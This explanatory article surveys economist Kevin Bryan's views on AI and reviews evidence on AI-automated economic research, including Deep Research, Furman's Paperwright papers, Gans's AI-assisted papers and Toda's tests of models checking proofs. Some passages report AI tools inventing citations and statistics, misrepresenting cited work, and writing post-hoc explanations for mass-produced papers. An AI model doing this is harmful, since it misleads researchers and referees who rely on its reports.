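# Kevin Bryan on AI and the automation of economic research and science

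## Who is Kevin Bryan, and what does he say economists get wrong about AI?

Kevin Bryan is an innovation economist at the University of Toronto who studies where new technologies come from, how firms adopt them, and what governments can do to encourage them. He often writes about artificial intelligence, especially large language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and can write, reason and program. He holds two views that seldom go together. He accepts the AI laboratories' forecasts of what their models will be able to do, and thinks this will include much of the skilled work of economic research. He also expects companies, governments and universities to take many years to make good use of them.

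According to his curriculum vitae, Bryan worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond from 2006 to 2008, then earned a doctorate at Northwestern University. He joined Toronto's Rotman School of Management in 2014 and became associate professor of strategic management there in 2021. One of his doctoral advisers was the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. School of Cities' *Kevin Bryan*, a university profile, describes his work on why firms pursue research projects that are inefficient for society, how startups find their first employees, and when antitrust authorities should worry about the purchase of a fast-growing startup. He was already studying AI before the chatbots arrived. RePEc's *Kevin Bryan* lists a 2020 paper with Susan Athey and Joshua Gans on when an organization should leave a decision to a machine.

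Many economists know Bryan first from *A Fine Theorem*, a blog that grew out of the notes he kept on papers as a doctoral student. In 2026 he told Justified Posteriors, a podcast on the economics of AI, that he used to write up perhaps a hundred papers a year, and that two Nobel laureates had asked him to read through their prize speeches. He also co-founded a course on innovation for doctoral students at the National Bureau of Economic Research, where many economists first circulate their work.

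Several of his activities give him a stake in the subject. He co-founded All Day TA, which turns a professor's course material into an AI teaching assistant and, he says, has more than a hundred universities as customers. CABE's *Kevin Bryan*, a biographical note from the Canadian Association for Business Economics, names Harvard, Stanford, Chicago and Berkeley among them. He promotes the product openly, and Bryan (2025) began one post praising its quizzes with "I know it's my company". He is chief economist of the Toronto site of Creative Destruction Lab, an accelerator that coaches young companies and introduces them to investors. It has taken in AI startups since 2016. He has also written benchmark questions, which developers use to measure their models, for a large AI laboratory that he does not name.

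Most of this would incline a person to think well of AI's abilities, but not so obviously to expect slow adoption. As the founder of an AI startup, Bryan has little to gain from saying that sales to institutions have almost nothing to do with product quality, and that firms such as Microsoft and Salesforce will take most of the business because they already have the customers. He learned this by selling to universities, so it deserves some weight, though they are unusually slow buyers.

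Bryan also edits a journal of the American Economic Association, so he handles papers that other economists submit. An economist usually starts a paper with a question and searches the earlier literature for existing answers. The economist then builds a mathematical model and works out what follows from its assumptions, or gathers data and looks for a way to tell cause from coincidence. Many papers do both. Either approach requires code to clean the data, run the estimates or solve the model numerically. The economist then writes the paper and posts a public version, called a working paper, which colleagues criticize in seminars, often years before a journal accepts it. The final stage is peer review, in which an editor sends the manuscript to a few anonymous specialists, called referees, who recommend rejection, revision or acceptance. A machine could be good at some of these stages and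 poor at others.

### The seven-book review

Bryan set out his view of the field in *The Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence: A Multidisciplinary, Multi-book Review*, which he circulated in September 2025 and the *Journal of Economic Literature* published in March 2026. Most economics appears in articles, but Bryan chose to review books because, he says, they put the articles in context, take stands, and reach people outside the field. The economist Michael Cameron quotes this explanation in his blog post *Kevin Bryan on the economic impacts of AI* (2025).

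The oldest of the seven is *The Second Machine Age* (2014), in which Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee argued that computing was bringing a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. In *The Economic Impacts of AI*, a Hacker News user, cjbarber, summarized Bryan's complaint about the book as being about speed. The book describes a now-famous ride in a driverless car on a California highway. In 2026, Bryan observed that Toronto, home of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, still had no Waymos, the driverless taxis that Google developed.

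Bryan gives the most credit to *Prediction Machines* (2018) and *Power and Prediction* (2022), both by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. All three are his colleagues at Rotman, and Gans is a regular co-author of his. They argue that AI makes prediction cheaper, which raises the value of whatever people use along with it, above all judgment. For example, it is worth carrying an umbrella if *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of rain, *L* is the unpleasantness of getting wet and *c* is the nuisance of carrying the umbrella. A forecast provides *p*, but people still need judgment to decide *L* and *c*.

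The podcast's hosts asked Bryan whether this division still held, since language models seem to do a fair amount of judging. He answered that judgment was always a matter of degree. With enough data on a person's reactions to light and heavy rain, a machine can also estimate *L* and *c*. But he thinks mach​ine judgment is still limited in practice, because today's models keep a few notes about each user and do not retrain on that user's preferences.

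The three authors did change their minds about what holds AI back. Their second book opens with "We were wrong", according to IET's *book review power and prediction*. They argue in it that the large gains come when a firm rebuilds a whole system around the technology. Similarly, factory owners gained little from merely replacing the steam engine with an electric motor; the benefits came when they reorganized their factories around electric power.

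Among the remaining economics and management books, *The Data Economy* (2025), by Isaac Baley and Laura Veldkamp, treats data as an asset that many users can share without using it up. In cjbarber's summary, private data becomes relatively more valuable as models get cheaper. Matthew Beane's *The Skill Code* (2024) is about apprenticeship. For example, if a robot lets a senior surgeon work alone, the junior surgeon gets no practice. Ethan Mollick's *Co-Intelligence* (2024) describes the "jagged frontier", where a model can be superhuman at one task and hopeless at a similar one, so managers struggle to know where to use it. The seventh work, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), is very different from these books.

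Bryan concludes in the review's abstract that economists can now explain well what AI does "within existing production functions". A production function is a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields, so economists can say what happens when a firm gets a cheaper input but otherwise works roughly as before. He finds little guidance in the books on the transformative scenarios that many AI researchers consider plausible, such as a sudden acceleration of science or a large shift of income from workers to owners of capital. On the podcast, he added that few of the books from 2023 to 2025 had taught him much that the older ones had not.

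### Why he expects slow adoption

Bryan's most distinctive contribution to this literature is about organizations. He developed it in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* (2025), a comment on a paper by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh about AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Bryan accepts that agents are improving fast, but explains why their effect on the economy will fall far short of what the technology would allow. His central term is "architecture", which he takes from Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark's work on why established firms fail. It covers the parts of an organization and its surroundings that change slowly, such as senior managers' skills, long-standing understandings with suppliers, licensing rules and law.

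Bryan ranks five hurdles for an AI agent, from easiest to hardest. First, someone must be able to explain the task to it, and second, it must actually try to do the task. Those two are technical, and for the sake of argument he assumes that engineers solve them. Third, the agent must succeed when it deals with people and other agents who have their own aims. Fourth, it must get the information it needs from colleagues, some of whom will prefer not to share it. The hardest hurdle is that customers, partners and regulators must let it act. Bryan imagines a carmaker whose agent negotiates a 20,000-page contract for parts, covering more contingencies than a human could follow. It is unclear who would sign the contract, and whether that person would be liable for terms that nobody can read.

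Bryan draws his evidence from history. A farmer in 1885 could have foreseen electric light in the kitchen and a faster trip to market, but the gains in farm productivity came from the tractor and the electric pump. The tractor also required new plows, adjustable wheels for cotton and corn, larger farms, grain silos, and newly trained mechanics. Bryan writes that thirty years later, the same farmer would still have been waiting for many of the benefits.

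Andrey Fradkin, one of the podcast's hosts, objected that diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use, has sped up, and that nearly everyone has already tried AI. Bryan replied that adoption happens in four stages. First, individuals use a new tool for tasks they already do, which is quick and needs nobody's permission. Second, organizations use it for existing tasks. Third, they take on new tasks that the tool has made worthwhile. Fourth, they take on new tasks that also require outsiders to change, as container shipping did. Bryan said he had not met any large established organization that had reached the third stage for anything important.

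That is an observation from one well-connected person, and some of his historical examples support it less well than he suggests. He says, for instance, that the Covid vaccine existed in January 2020 and that government caused all of the delay after that. But only a design existed in January, and nobody knew that it worked until the results of the large trials came out in November. New firms can also avoid old architecture by replacing the companies that have it, and Bryan grants that organizations change faster when their survival is at stake. He answers that replacement takes time too, and that nobody can out-compete a government.

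### The questions economists have left open

The economics of adoption may be in decent shape, but Bryan thinks economists are choosing the wrong things to study. He complains about papers that measure how much faster people finish a ten-minute task with the AI of 2025, and he expects nobody to read them in five years. He wants research on AI's effect on science instead. In his experience, policymakers make a similar error when they plan for "the AI of today plus epsilon", meaning today's systems with a trivial improvement.

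In the forecasting surveys Bryan has worked on, economists and laboratory researchers made much the same technical projections, so disbelief does not seem to explain what he says economists get wrong. The economists surveyed had all published on AI and had chosen to take part, so they may be more interested in the subject than the profession at large. Still, many economists seem to accept the forecasts when asked and then write papers that would make sense only if the forecasts were wrong.

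The review lists many open questions. How should a central bank respond if AI pushes prices down and unemployment up at once? What taxes suit an economy in which capital takes a growing share of income? Should patents become stronger or weaker, and what early signs would warn of trouble or of a growth takeoff? Bryan has started working on the tax question. He begins with the Chamley–Judd result, a classic finding that a government should not tax income from capital in the long run, and adds the condition that AI must not reduce workers' total earnings. He says the best tax policy under that condition looks nothing like current proposals.

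Cameron thought these questions might be the most interesting part of the essay, but he found Bryan's question about what universities should teach differently too narrow. He argues that universities must also work out how to teach and assess, and that they can't do so without some idea of what jobs will remain for graduates once AI does the low-level work on which new graduates used to learn. He raises the possibility that AI makes mass university education obsolete while elite universities survive. His objection is a fair criticism of the essay but less fair to Bryan, who wrote in May 2025 that teaching and evaluation both have to change, and whose company sells a replacement for the take-home assignment.

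### Taking "Situational Awareness" seriously

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* online, and Bryan had to persuade people to include it in a book review. He gives the first chapter to all his students and tells them to believe it, and he knows of no other chapter that explains the past few years so well. The chapter mostly extrapolates from past trends. Aschenbrenner estimates that the computing power behind the best models grows about threefold a year and that better algorithms add roughly another threefold gain, so effective computing power rises about tenfold a year. He then adds the gains from giving a chatbot tools and letting it work as an agent. Such growth took models from the level of a preschooler to that of a good high-school student between 2019 and 2023, and he expected another jump of the same size by 2027.

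Bryan's claim for the work as a whole is more limited. In a passage of the review that Cameron quotes, he calls it "simply a fact" that Aschenbrenner's outlook is closer than milder analyses to the typical view of AI researchers and the people who run the leading laboratories. He argues that economists who want to be heard in that debate need to understand how those people think about AI. Aschenbrenner goes much further in the later chapters than in the first. In cjbarber's summary, he projects that by about 2027 companies will be investing a trillion dollars a year in AI, and hundreds of millions of automated researchers will be doing a decade's work on algorithms in less than a year. cjbarber notes that Bryan does not say he agrees, only that economists should analyze what would follow.

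Bryan believes Aschenbrenner's first chapter. He also thinks Aschenbrenner must be right that governments will take control of the most advanced systems. He compares this with the early years of nuclear technology, the subject of his dissertation, when inventors could not publish their patents. But he does not expect the economic takeoff forecast in the third chapter. If he did, he says, he would want the government to borrow all it could and spend the money on chip production.

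Bryan makes this selection by deciding whom to trust on each subject. On the technical state of AI in 2030, he accepts the most common answer among researchers inside the laboratories, asking, "On what grounds would I disagree?" The most common answer is a safer guide than the most prominent one, since Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is at about the 99th percentile of optimism in Bryan's surveys. The laboratory researchers' careers and shares depend on progress, which is a reason to discount what they say. So far, though, at least in mathematics, every group in Bryan's surveys has forecast too little progress on a hard benchmark. He wishes some of the laboratory researchers "would close their mouths" when they predict how many people will have jobs.

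Bryan assigns some questions to neither computer scientists nor social scientists alone. Computer scientists can establish a scaling law, which describes how a model's prediction error falls as computing power, data and model size grow. But Bryan wants specialists in medicine to work with economists to estimate how much a better prediction of a protein's structure helps in making a new drug, because that is a question about the production function of medicine. Social scientists would then work out the effects on the rest of the economy.

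Seth Benzell, the podcast's other host, asked where this leaves Aschenbrenner's ladder from high-school student to college student to professor. Bryan counted it among the technical forecasts to take from computer scientists. That seems to defer to them too much. They can measure whether a model gets a professor's score on a test, but people who write and referee papers can better judge whether it can do a professor's research.

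## Can AI produce publishable economics research?

In early February 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web, runs code and writes a sourced report in minutes. Bryan posted his impressions the same day, writing that "for B-level journals, you can publish papers you 'wrote' in a day", a line that others soon repeated.

*We're in Deep Research*, a roundup of early reactions, quotes most of the post, and the context changes how the line about B-level journals reads. Bryan had asked for a paper on the economics of the McKinley tariff of 1890 that used modern trade theory, and had given the tool a couple of paragraphs of guidance. He thought the result was "not bad" and said he had refereed worse. He then asked for a theory paper on a problem he described. The tool went through a few dozen articles and wrote a model that slightly extended an old one by Scotchmer and Green.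 Bryan called the result "quite far away from even one novel result". The line about B-level journals came at the end, in a warning that academia was about to receive an "insane" amount of AI slop.

Bryan's post touches on three standards that are easy to confuse. A paper is complete if it has an argument, evidence and references in the usual places. It is publishable if some journal would accept it. It adds knowledge if economists learn something true from it that they did not already know. Bryan had a complete tariff paper and expected weaker journals to publish such papers, but he saw nothing new in the theory draft.

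On February 13, 2025, The Economist's *The danger of relying on OpenAI's Deep Research* quoted his line as an example of economists "in raptures", but left out the warning about slop. The columnist then tried Deep Research. It could work out the average unemployment rate of France, Germany and Italy, weighted by population. But it gave the wrong figure for what young American households spent on whisky in 2021, although official statistics contain the exact answer, $20. It also gave the wrong figure for the share of British businesses using AI.

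The columnist also noticed that the tool tended to repeat whatever view appears most often in print. Unless told otherwise, it assumed that American income inequality had soared since the 1960s, which many experts dispute. It repeated the popular reading of Adam Smith's "invisible hand" even though its sources included Emma Rothschild's 1994 paper against that reading. Finally, the columnist worried that users might miss out on good ideas, since people often get their best ones when they notice gaps and contradictions during their own research.

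The data errors are now mostly gone, since the AI agents of 2026 download official files and run regressions on them. By October 2026, Irwin (2026), in *AI economic research is getting really good*, called AI tools "shockingly good at carrying out much of the work" of the profession. The tendency toward common opinion lasted longer. The worry about shortcuts does not depend on the model's quality, and a better model may increase it because the user has less reason to look at the sources.

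### Literature reviews and code

*AI Agents for Economic Research* (Korinek 2025) is the standard guide to these tools for economists, and Korinek thanks Bryan for comments on it. It dates from August 2025, when the leading models were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a deep-research system, one agent splits a question into parts, other agents search for each part at the same time, and the first agent combines what they find. Korinek reports that literature reviews that once took weeks now take less than an hour. But the agents sometimes miss the most important papers, especially in young fields, which is a serious weakness for anyone checking whether a question is still open.

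Korinek is more enthusiastic about code. With Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, he described an econometric tool in plain English and got a working program that loads a file, runs the regression and draws the charts. He warns that agents invent citations and statistics, that one agent's mistake can pass through the others into the final report, and that a small change in the request can change the result. He thought agents "still struggle with genuine economic reasoning" and repeat common misconceptions, much as The Economist had found six months earlier. He advises supervising them as a professor supervises research assistants.

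The citation problem has since become smaller but harder to spot. Andrew Chen of the Federal Reserve Board produced a paper on hedging against an AI catastrophe using OpenAI's o1 for the theory, Claude Sonnet for the prose and Deep Research for the literature review. According to a summary of Chen's *Prompts-to-Paper*, the paper contained no invented references, but about one citation in every 15 to 20 misrepresented the work it cited. A referee can catch an invented title with a quick search, but has to open the cited paper to catch a misreading.

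### Data analysis

Two careful economists with the same data often get different answers, because each makes dozens of small choices about whom to include and what to compare. Serafin Grundl used this variation to compare human researchers with AI systems. RM Compare's *When AI Beats Economists* (2026) describes how 146 human research teams and three AI systems estimated the effect on full-time employment of DACA, the American program that lets some immigrants who arrived as children work legally. Everyone had the same data and three tasks. The first task left the method almost entirely open, and each later task prescribed more of it.

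Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* compares human economists with OpenAI's Codex, running either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.6. The economists and the AI systems generally arrived at similar median estimates. Estimates also varied a good deal between runs of the same model, but the human estimates included more extreme values.

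Grundl then had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each review and rank the same 300 groups of four submissions. Each group had one submission from a human team and one from each AI system. All three reviewers produced the same average ranking, with GPT-5.4 first, followed by GPT-5.3-Codex, Opus 4.6 and the humans.

The estimates are better evidence than the ranking. Two of the three reviewer models had also been contestants. Simple favoritism can't explain the order, since Opus 4.6 ranked its own submissions below those of both OpenAI models. But the models may all rate a certain kind of thorough, tidy write-up more highly than a human referee would, so the ranking is weak evidence of what a journal would accept.

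Even the estimates can't be checked for accuracy, because nobody knows DACA's true effect. Marginal Revolution suggests that the AIs' narrower spread is a sign that they hallucinate less than people do. That would make sense if the extreme human estimates were mistakes, but models with similar training could also cluster around a shared mistake. The comparison does show that by early 2026 an agent could do a standard piece of applied econometrics much as a typical research team would, once it was given the question and the data.

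### Theory

Bryan now has his own example from theory, where he had seen nothing new from AI as of February 2025. He told Justified Posteriors that he had been stuck on a paper for years because he could not prove one result. GPT-5.4 Pro also failed to prove it, but its write-up contained a theorem he had never seen about polytopes, which extend polygons and polyhedra to any number of dimensions. Bryan used the theorem to finish the proof. He said he felt "like a dad beating his teenage kid in basketball", happy but aware that it might be the last time.

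This case meets the hardest standard because it ended in a new proof. The model contributed wide knowledge of neighboring mathematics, and Bryan saw which piece would help. He names neither the paper nor the theorem, so it's hard to judge how much of the difficulty the theorem removed.

In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), Alexis Akira Toda, a theorist at Emory University, tested a different skill, finding the flaw in a proof that the profession had accepted. He chose four published papers with errors he had helped to find or correct. He asked several models whether each paper's key result was right, then challenged their answers.

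The most famous of the four is Jean Tirole's 1985 paper on asset bubbles, with more than 2,000 citations. In one proof, Tirole considers an economy with an asset that pays dividends. As a certain quantity shrinks to zero, the economy comes to resemble a simpler one without the asset, so he concludes that the interest rate must approach its level in the simpler economy. But the argument does not rule out another path, where the interest rate rises without limit while the capital stock shrinks to zero.

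Every model initially accepted the result. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the strongest, reported "correct result, correct core logic" and made a few complaints about rigor. When Toda pointed to the doubtful step and asked why it held, the model identified the faulty case. After several more prompts, it produced a counterexample with a complete proof. Claude Opus 4.8 acknowledged the gap after a few challenges, but its counterexample violated one of Tirole's assumptions. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a free model, kept defending the proof until Toda uploaded his published correction. Refine, a service that checks papers for $50 each, initially listed only minor issues, though its chat function later built a counterexample with few hints.

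Toda writes in his abstract that "no model located a true error without substantial human guidance". That is right for Tirole's paper but seems too strong for two of the others. Narayana Kocherlakota's 1992 proof assumed that a sequence that never settles down must keep making jumps of at least some fixed size. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro rejected this on the first prompt with the counterexample sin(log(*t* + 1)), which swings between −1 and 1 forever but in ever smaller steps. It then gave a proof of Kocherlakota's original claim that Toda found more elegant than the correction he had published with Kocherlakota. On the first prompt, it also found gaps in a 2019 paper by John Stachurski and Toda.

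These successes are weaker evidence because Toda told the model which proposition to check each time, and the corrections had been public for years, so the model may have seen them in training. The Tirole test is better evidence because Toda turned off web search and memory, and the model's counterexample differed from the one he had published that month. However, a draft of his correction had been online since July 2025.

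The dispute over the fourth paper, by Jianjun Miao and Pengfei Wang, was about whether its "bubble" was a bubble in the usual sense. Claude and ChatGPT both correctly answered that it was not, but Toda's question had already stated the usual definition.

Toda mentions that an OpenAI model had recently disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős, so the failures on Tirole probably weren't due to a lack of mathematical ability. More likely, the models trust published proofs too readily, as human referees often do. Ten reviewers and advisers assessed the Stachurski–Toda paper for four journals, and as far as Toda can tell, none of them read the proof. He concludes that a competent person with ChatGPT Pro would probably do better than the typical referee. It also follows that being publishable is weak evidence that a theory paper is correct.

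*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes one way to work with models that make confident mistakes. Claude Opus 4.8 derives results, and in one of the three methods GPT-5.5 acts as a hostile checker. The test problem was how to use prices to deter people from manipulating a system. The "most finished-looking output was the least verified", which is a problem for editors because they see the finished version first. In the author's judgment, economic significance was still out of reach.

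### Whole papers

Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov show in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2025) how little it now takes to produce a complete paper. They began with 31,460 quantities computed from company accounts, any of which might predict stock returns. Removing duplicates and those with too little data left 17,074. Of these, 7,102 passed a first test at the 5 percent level, though about 850 would have passed by chance if none of them predicted returns. Harder tests, including an adjustment for six known risk factors, cut the number to 183. A comparison with more than 200 published anomalies left 96.

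Conventional statistical methods did all of that. The authors used language models only afterwards. GPT-3.5 Turbo invented names for the predictors, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote three papers about each, 288 in total, with some imaginary citations. For the version in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, the authors used Claude Opus 4.1 to write four papers on each of 95 predictors. According to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*, this produced 380 papers in roughly 12 hours.

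In *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2026) had a model write four papers on each predictor. The four papers report the same numbers but explain them differently. One says that information spreads slowly among investors, another appeals to firms' production, a third appeals to households' consumption, and the fourth uses whatever explanation the model chooses. Each theory fits because the model wrote it after the results were in. Researchers call this HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known", and Novy-Marx and Velikov present their experiment partly as a warning that AI could industrialize it. The statistical tests may have found real predictors, but the written explanations add almost no knowledge, since a reader can't tell which of the four is right.

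Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, has handed much more of the work to AI. In August 2026 he built a system called Paperwright on Anthropic's Claude. On the morning of November 18 he typed one sentence about the effects of Britain's minimum-wage increase, and three hours later he had a 90-page paper. Furman (2026) says in *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* that he "taught a class and had lunch" while the system ran.

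In *AI-Generated Economics Papers*, Furman (2026) describes how Claude chooses a question, reads the literature, gathers data, runs the analysis and writes the paper. It then revises the paper after reports from simulated referees and checks every number and citation against its source. To guard against HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known), it writes and time-stamps its analysis plan before it sees any results. One of the five papers he has posted, on who buys new US Treasury debt, fully reports the failure of its planned test. The test failed because the Treasury signals its intentions so well that its announcements contain little news.

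Another of the five papers examines whether a county's first data center raises electricity prices. Using data from 182 counties, it estimates a −0.4 percent change in household prices over six years, with a standard error of 0.7. A more cautious calculation gives a range of about −5 to +4.5 percent, so an increase that households would notice is still possible.

The five papers are complete, but Furman says that nobody has verified them, that he has not submitted them anywhere, and that they may contain mistakes, so we can't yet tell from them whether such work is publishable. He also contributed more to some of them than "almost no human help" suggests. In his 200-word request for the data-center paper, he names the price data, proposes using air permits for backup generators to determine when the centers opened, and lists the statistical estimators. In the Treasury request, he even explains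 what earlier papers had missed. A referee would count much of that as the paper's contribution. The minimum-wage paper is a better test of what Claude can do alone, because Furman's request for it was only one sentence.

Project APE at the University of Zurich compares automated papers head-to-head with articles of the quality that the *American Economic Review* publishes. The automated papers win 4.7 to 7.6 percent of the time, according to a summary of *Claude Code 27*.

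The best evidence for Bryan's claim about B-level journals comes from his colleague Joshua Gans. Gans used o1-pro, a model older than Deep Research, to see whether he could turn an idea he had long had, "a fairly non-serious one", into a publishable paper in under an hour. Bryan had allowed a whole day. *Economics Letters* published the paper, though Gans says it is far from a great one. He is also an experienced theorist who started with his own idea, so his success does not show that a novice could do the same.

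The slop that Bryan predicted has arrived too. Crooked Timber's *Ravens and robots* (2026) complains of a flood that "threatens to overwhelm the whole journal process", partly because referees are also using AI. Such papers can be hard to judge. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro wrote Gans an econometrics paper from a single prompt in 19 minutes and 10 seconds, and he had no idea whether it was nonsense. ChatGPT itself said the paper needed more work, while Gemini said it would probably be publishable if someone carried out the proposal.

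After his one-hour paper, Gans spent 2025 working through his list of undeveloped ideas with AI, as fast as he could. He skipped the usual discussions with colleagues and sent papers to journals as soon as he was satisfied with them. Lower-ranked journals accepted a few, some better ones asked for revisions, and the top journals he tried turned him down.

Gans had checked the algebra carefully, so the errors that got through were subtler. In game theory, an author must specify what each player knows at each point and which notion of equilibrium applies. Gans had usually kept his models simple enough to check these by intuition. With AI, he was tempted to build more general models in which his intuition no longer worked, and in some papers he claimed more about the equilibria than he had established. Usually only one referee noticed. He was able to fix the papers, but with different referees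 the errors might have been published.

The other problem was that Gans pursued some weak ideas. A difficult project normally forces a researcher to stop and ask whether it is worth continuing. With AI, the work never got hard enough for that, so Gans finished papers on waiting at airports and leaving a theater, and learned only from referees that the ideas were not very significant. He also padded better papers with extensions because AI made them so easy to write.

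Gans calls his attempt at fast research with little human input "a failure", and he expects human judgment to remain essential even if the models improve greatly. One person's year with the models of 2025 can't support such a general forecast, especially since he deliberately cut out the colleagues who might have stopped him. AI did help him with a dense paper by Carnehl and Schneider, which he used as the basis for several papers he still thinks well of. He continues to use AI from the start of each project, but now puts every paper aside for at least a month before releasing it.

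## What work does Bryan think will be left for economists?

Bryan shares Gans's faith in human judgment. He draws career advice from it using comparative advantage, a principle economists usually apply to trade between countries. It holds that people should do the work in which their advantage over others, here including AI, is greatest or their disadvantage is smallest.

Bryan told Justified Posteriors in 2026 that AI now solves models quickly and cheaply, which is much of what theorists are trained to do. He therefore expects that a doctoral student whose specialty is solving models will not find a job. He says he loses out too, since being "really good at algebra is worthless now".

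His reason is that the student is "not as good as the AI", but this doesn't fully explain the job loss, because someone who is worse than AI at everything still has a comparative advantage in something. The student loses the job because AI does it for less money. Suppose a model takes a student a month to solve, and AI can solve it for $50. No department will pay the student more than $50 for that month, even if the student's solution is just as good. The student has to move to work that AI has not made cheap.

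Bryan recommends work that complements AI, meaning work that gains value as AI gets cheaper. His main example is the field experiment inside a firm, where an economist might change the training of some randomly chosen employees and compare them with the rest. AI can help with design, code and analysis, but somebody has to persuade the firm to take part, keep its managers cooperating for months and deal with problems. When the desk work takes less effort, the same team can attempt more, and Bryan wants these experiments to be far more ambitious than today's. He thinks they will be hard to automate for a while, and that fast-moving, managerial people will do better in academia than they used to.

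Bryan's recommendation of experiments is surprising. When Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer won the 2019 Nobel prize for their experiments on poverty, Bryan criticized Duflo's idea of the economist as a plumber who diagnoses and fixes small problems. He wrote that this was a fine job for a World Bank staffer but "a crazy use of the ...". When Fradkin asked how he could now recommend experiments, Bryan answered that "we've changed the price of the factors", meaning the inputs to research.

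Bryan used to complain that when a brilliant theorist spent a year on a small trial, the profession lost a year of theory that few others could have written. If AI can supply much of that theory, the profession loses less when a theorist runs a trial. So the two positions are consistent, and Bryan still objects to experiments that ignore theory and history. But he may have undervalued the trials even before AI. When the hosts made him choose between destroying Kremer's trials and Kremer's "O-ring" paper, a piece of theory he loves, Bryan kept the trials because they had probably saved a million lives.

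Fradkin, who works in marketing, also objected that social scientists have no agreed standard for what deserves study, so they look to the elite for permission. When an economist at MIT or Harvard publishes an experiment or a survey in a top journal, people with a comparative advantage in such work become free to do it too. Bryan agreed. His argument has a serious gap here because it values each scholar's work separately. If a leading economist's choice of method changes what hundreds of others do, the value of their work should count toward the value of that choice.

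### Can AI learn taste?

Bryan's other advice to students is to develop taste, his word for knowing which questions and results matter, and why. He says that if he were given twenty pieces of writing about chemistry, he could tell which were better written but not which one mattered. Judging what matters takes deep background knowledge. A good music critic can get an untrained listener to hear what is interesting in a piece of Bach, but only because the critic knows the history of music. So Bryan wants students to read more papers. He told Fradkin that they should still write macroeconomic models, though solving the model will no longer be their contribution.

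Fradkin suggested that students talk to an AI about papers instead of reading them, and Bryan replied only with a joke about the podcast. Reading a whole paper shows beginners things they often wouldn't know to ask about. But an AI that knows the literature could explain why a result mattered, as the critic does with Bach.

A bigger difficulty comes from Bryan's own rule about automation, that anything obvious "you can hill-climb on is cooked". If developers can score a model's attempts at a task, they can keep training it until it beats people. They seem to have plenty of ways to score taste, because citations, prizes and editors' decisions show what economists have thought important for decades. A developer could train a model to predict them.

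Bryan thinks AI can recognize a good paper, but not one that is good for a particular person's interests, because current models do not adapt to the individual user. He accepts that this might change with continual learning, in which a model would keep learning from each user after its release.

This defense is weak because universities hire economists for their ability to tell what will matter to other economists and to policymakers, not for knowing their own interests. Bryan partly concedes that kind of taste to AI. A model might also learn a scholar's interests without retraining, by reading everything the scholar has written, including notes and abandoned drafts.

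A better defense is that the scores are slow and unreliable. Citations take years to arrive and partly reflect fashion, and a model trained on what mattered in 2010 may be wrong about what matters in 2030. This defense would fail if a model could predict better than editors which new working papers economists will still use in ten years. Researchers could test this on old papers, using a model whose training data ends before anyone knew how those papers would fare.

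Lynne Kiesling makes a similar case to Bryan's in Knowledge Problem's *AI, Price Theory, and the Future of Economics Research*. She argues that AI makes it easy to search the literature, write code and produce competent drafts, so the ability to decide what is worth studying becomes relatively more valuable. She thinks economists have confused theory with formal mathematics. She sees theory as reasoning about tradeoffs, institutions and constraints, which becomes more valuable when a machine can do the mathematics.

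Kiesling expects the best opportunities to be in the study of contracts, authority and governance. Much of the evidence there is in archives, case comparisons and meeting transcripts, which economists avoided because they were hard to turn into clean data. AI makes this evidence easier to gather and interpret. She also cites Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan, who argue that algorithms can formalize judgments that scientists now make tacitly, such as which theory matters most in a given setting. Kiesling takes this as a sign that judgment is becoming more central, but if Mullainathan and Rambachan are right, machines could eventually take over some of it.

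Isaiah Andrews, an econometrician at MIT, is more explicit about how far such advice depends on a forecast. Andrews (2026), in *Some Thoughts on AI and Research*, a set of notes for his doctoral students, considers three possible futures:

- Models do all intellectual work better than people. Skills that students acquire now will then earn them little, so this possibility should not affect what they study if they have decided to stay in research.
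- Models become excellent at coding, writing and proofs but remain bad at some other things. If those include taste and the choice of problems, people who are good at them will do very well.
- Models stop improving soon. Students would still need to master them, since GPT-5.4 Pro is already much better than Andrews at proofs in convex analysis. He finds this future implausible.

Bryan's advice about taste assumes that models stay bad at choosing problems. Yet he also tells students to drop any job-market paper, the one they show to employers, that would not create value in the world of Aschenbrenner's first chapter. Models in that world reach the level of a professor and so come close to doing all intellectual work better than people. A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 will look for a job in about 2031 and then work for decades. Taste may be valuable for part of that career, but Bryan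 gives little reason to think it will stay valuable.

Andrews's practical advice is safer because students lose little by following it if the forecast is wrong. He tells them to experiment with the best models and to practice checking the output, which can sound plausible and be wrong in ways that only an expert notices. He also says his econometrics students should attend at least one applied lunch and one applied seminar a week from their third year, to learn what problems empirical researchers actually have.

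### Economists' output and their assistants

In *Equalizing or Polarizing?*, Tianyu Jiang, a doctoral candidate at the University of Michigan, and Yuqing Wang studied which economists have gained from AI so far. They combined the publication records of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), text-based measures of AI-assisted writing and a survey of 227 academic economists. According to EconoTimes' *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap* (2026), they found only weak evidence that AI changed average working-paper output, but larger differences between groups. After ChatGPT's release, economists without research assistants had a larger share of their papers in leading journals. Greater exposure to AI went with a smaller output gap between economists with and without assistants, but a larger gap between senior and junior economists.

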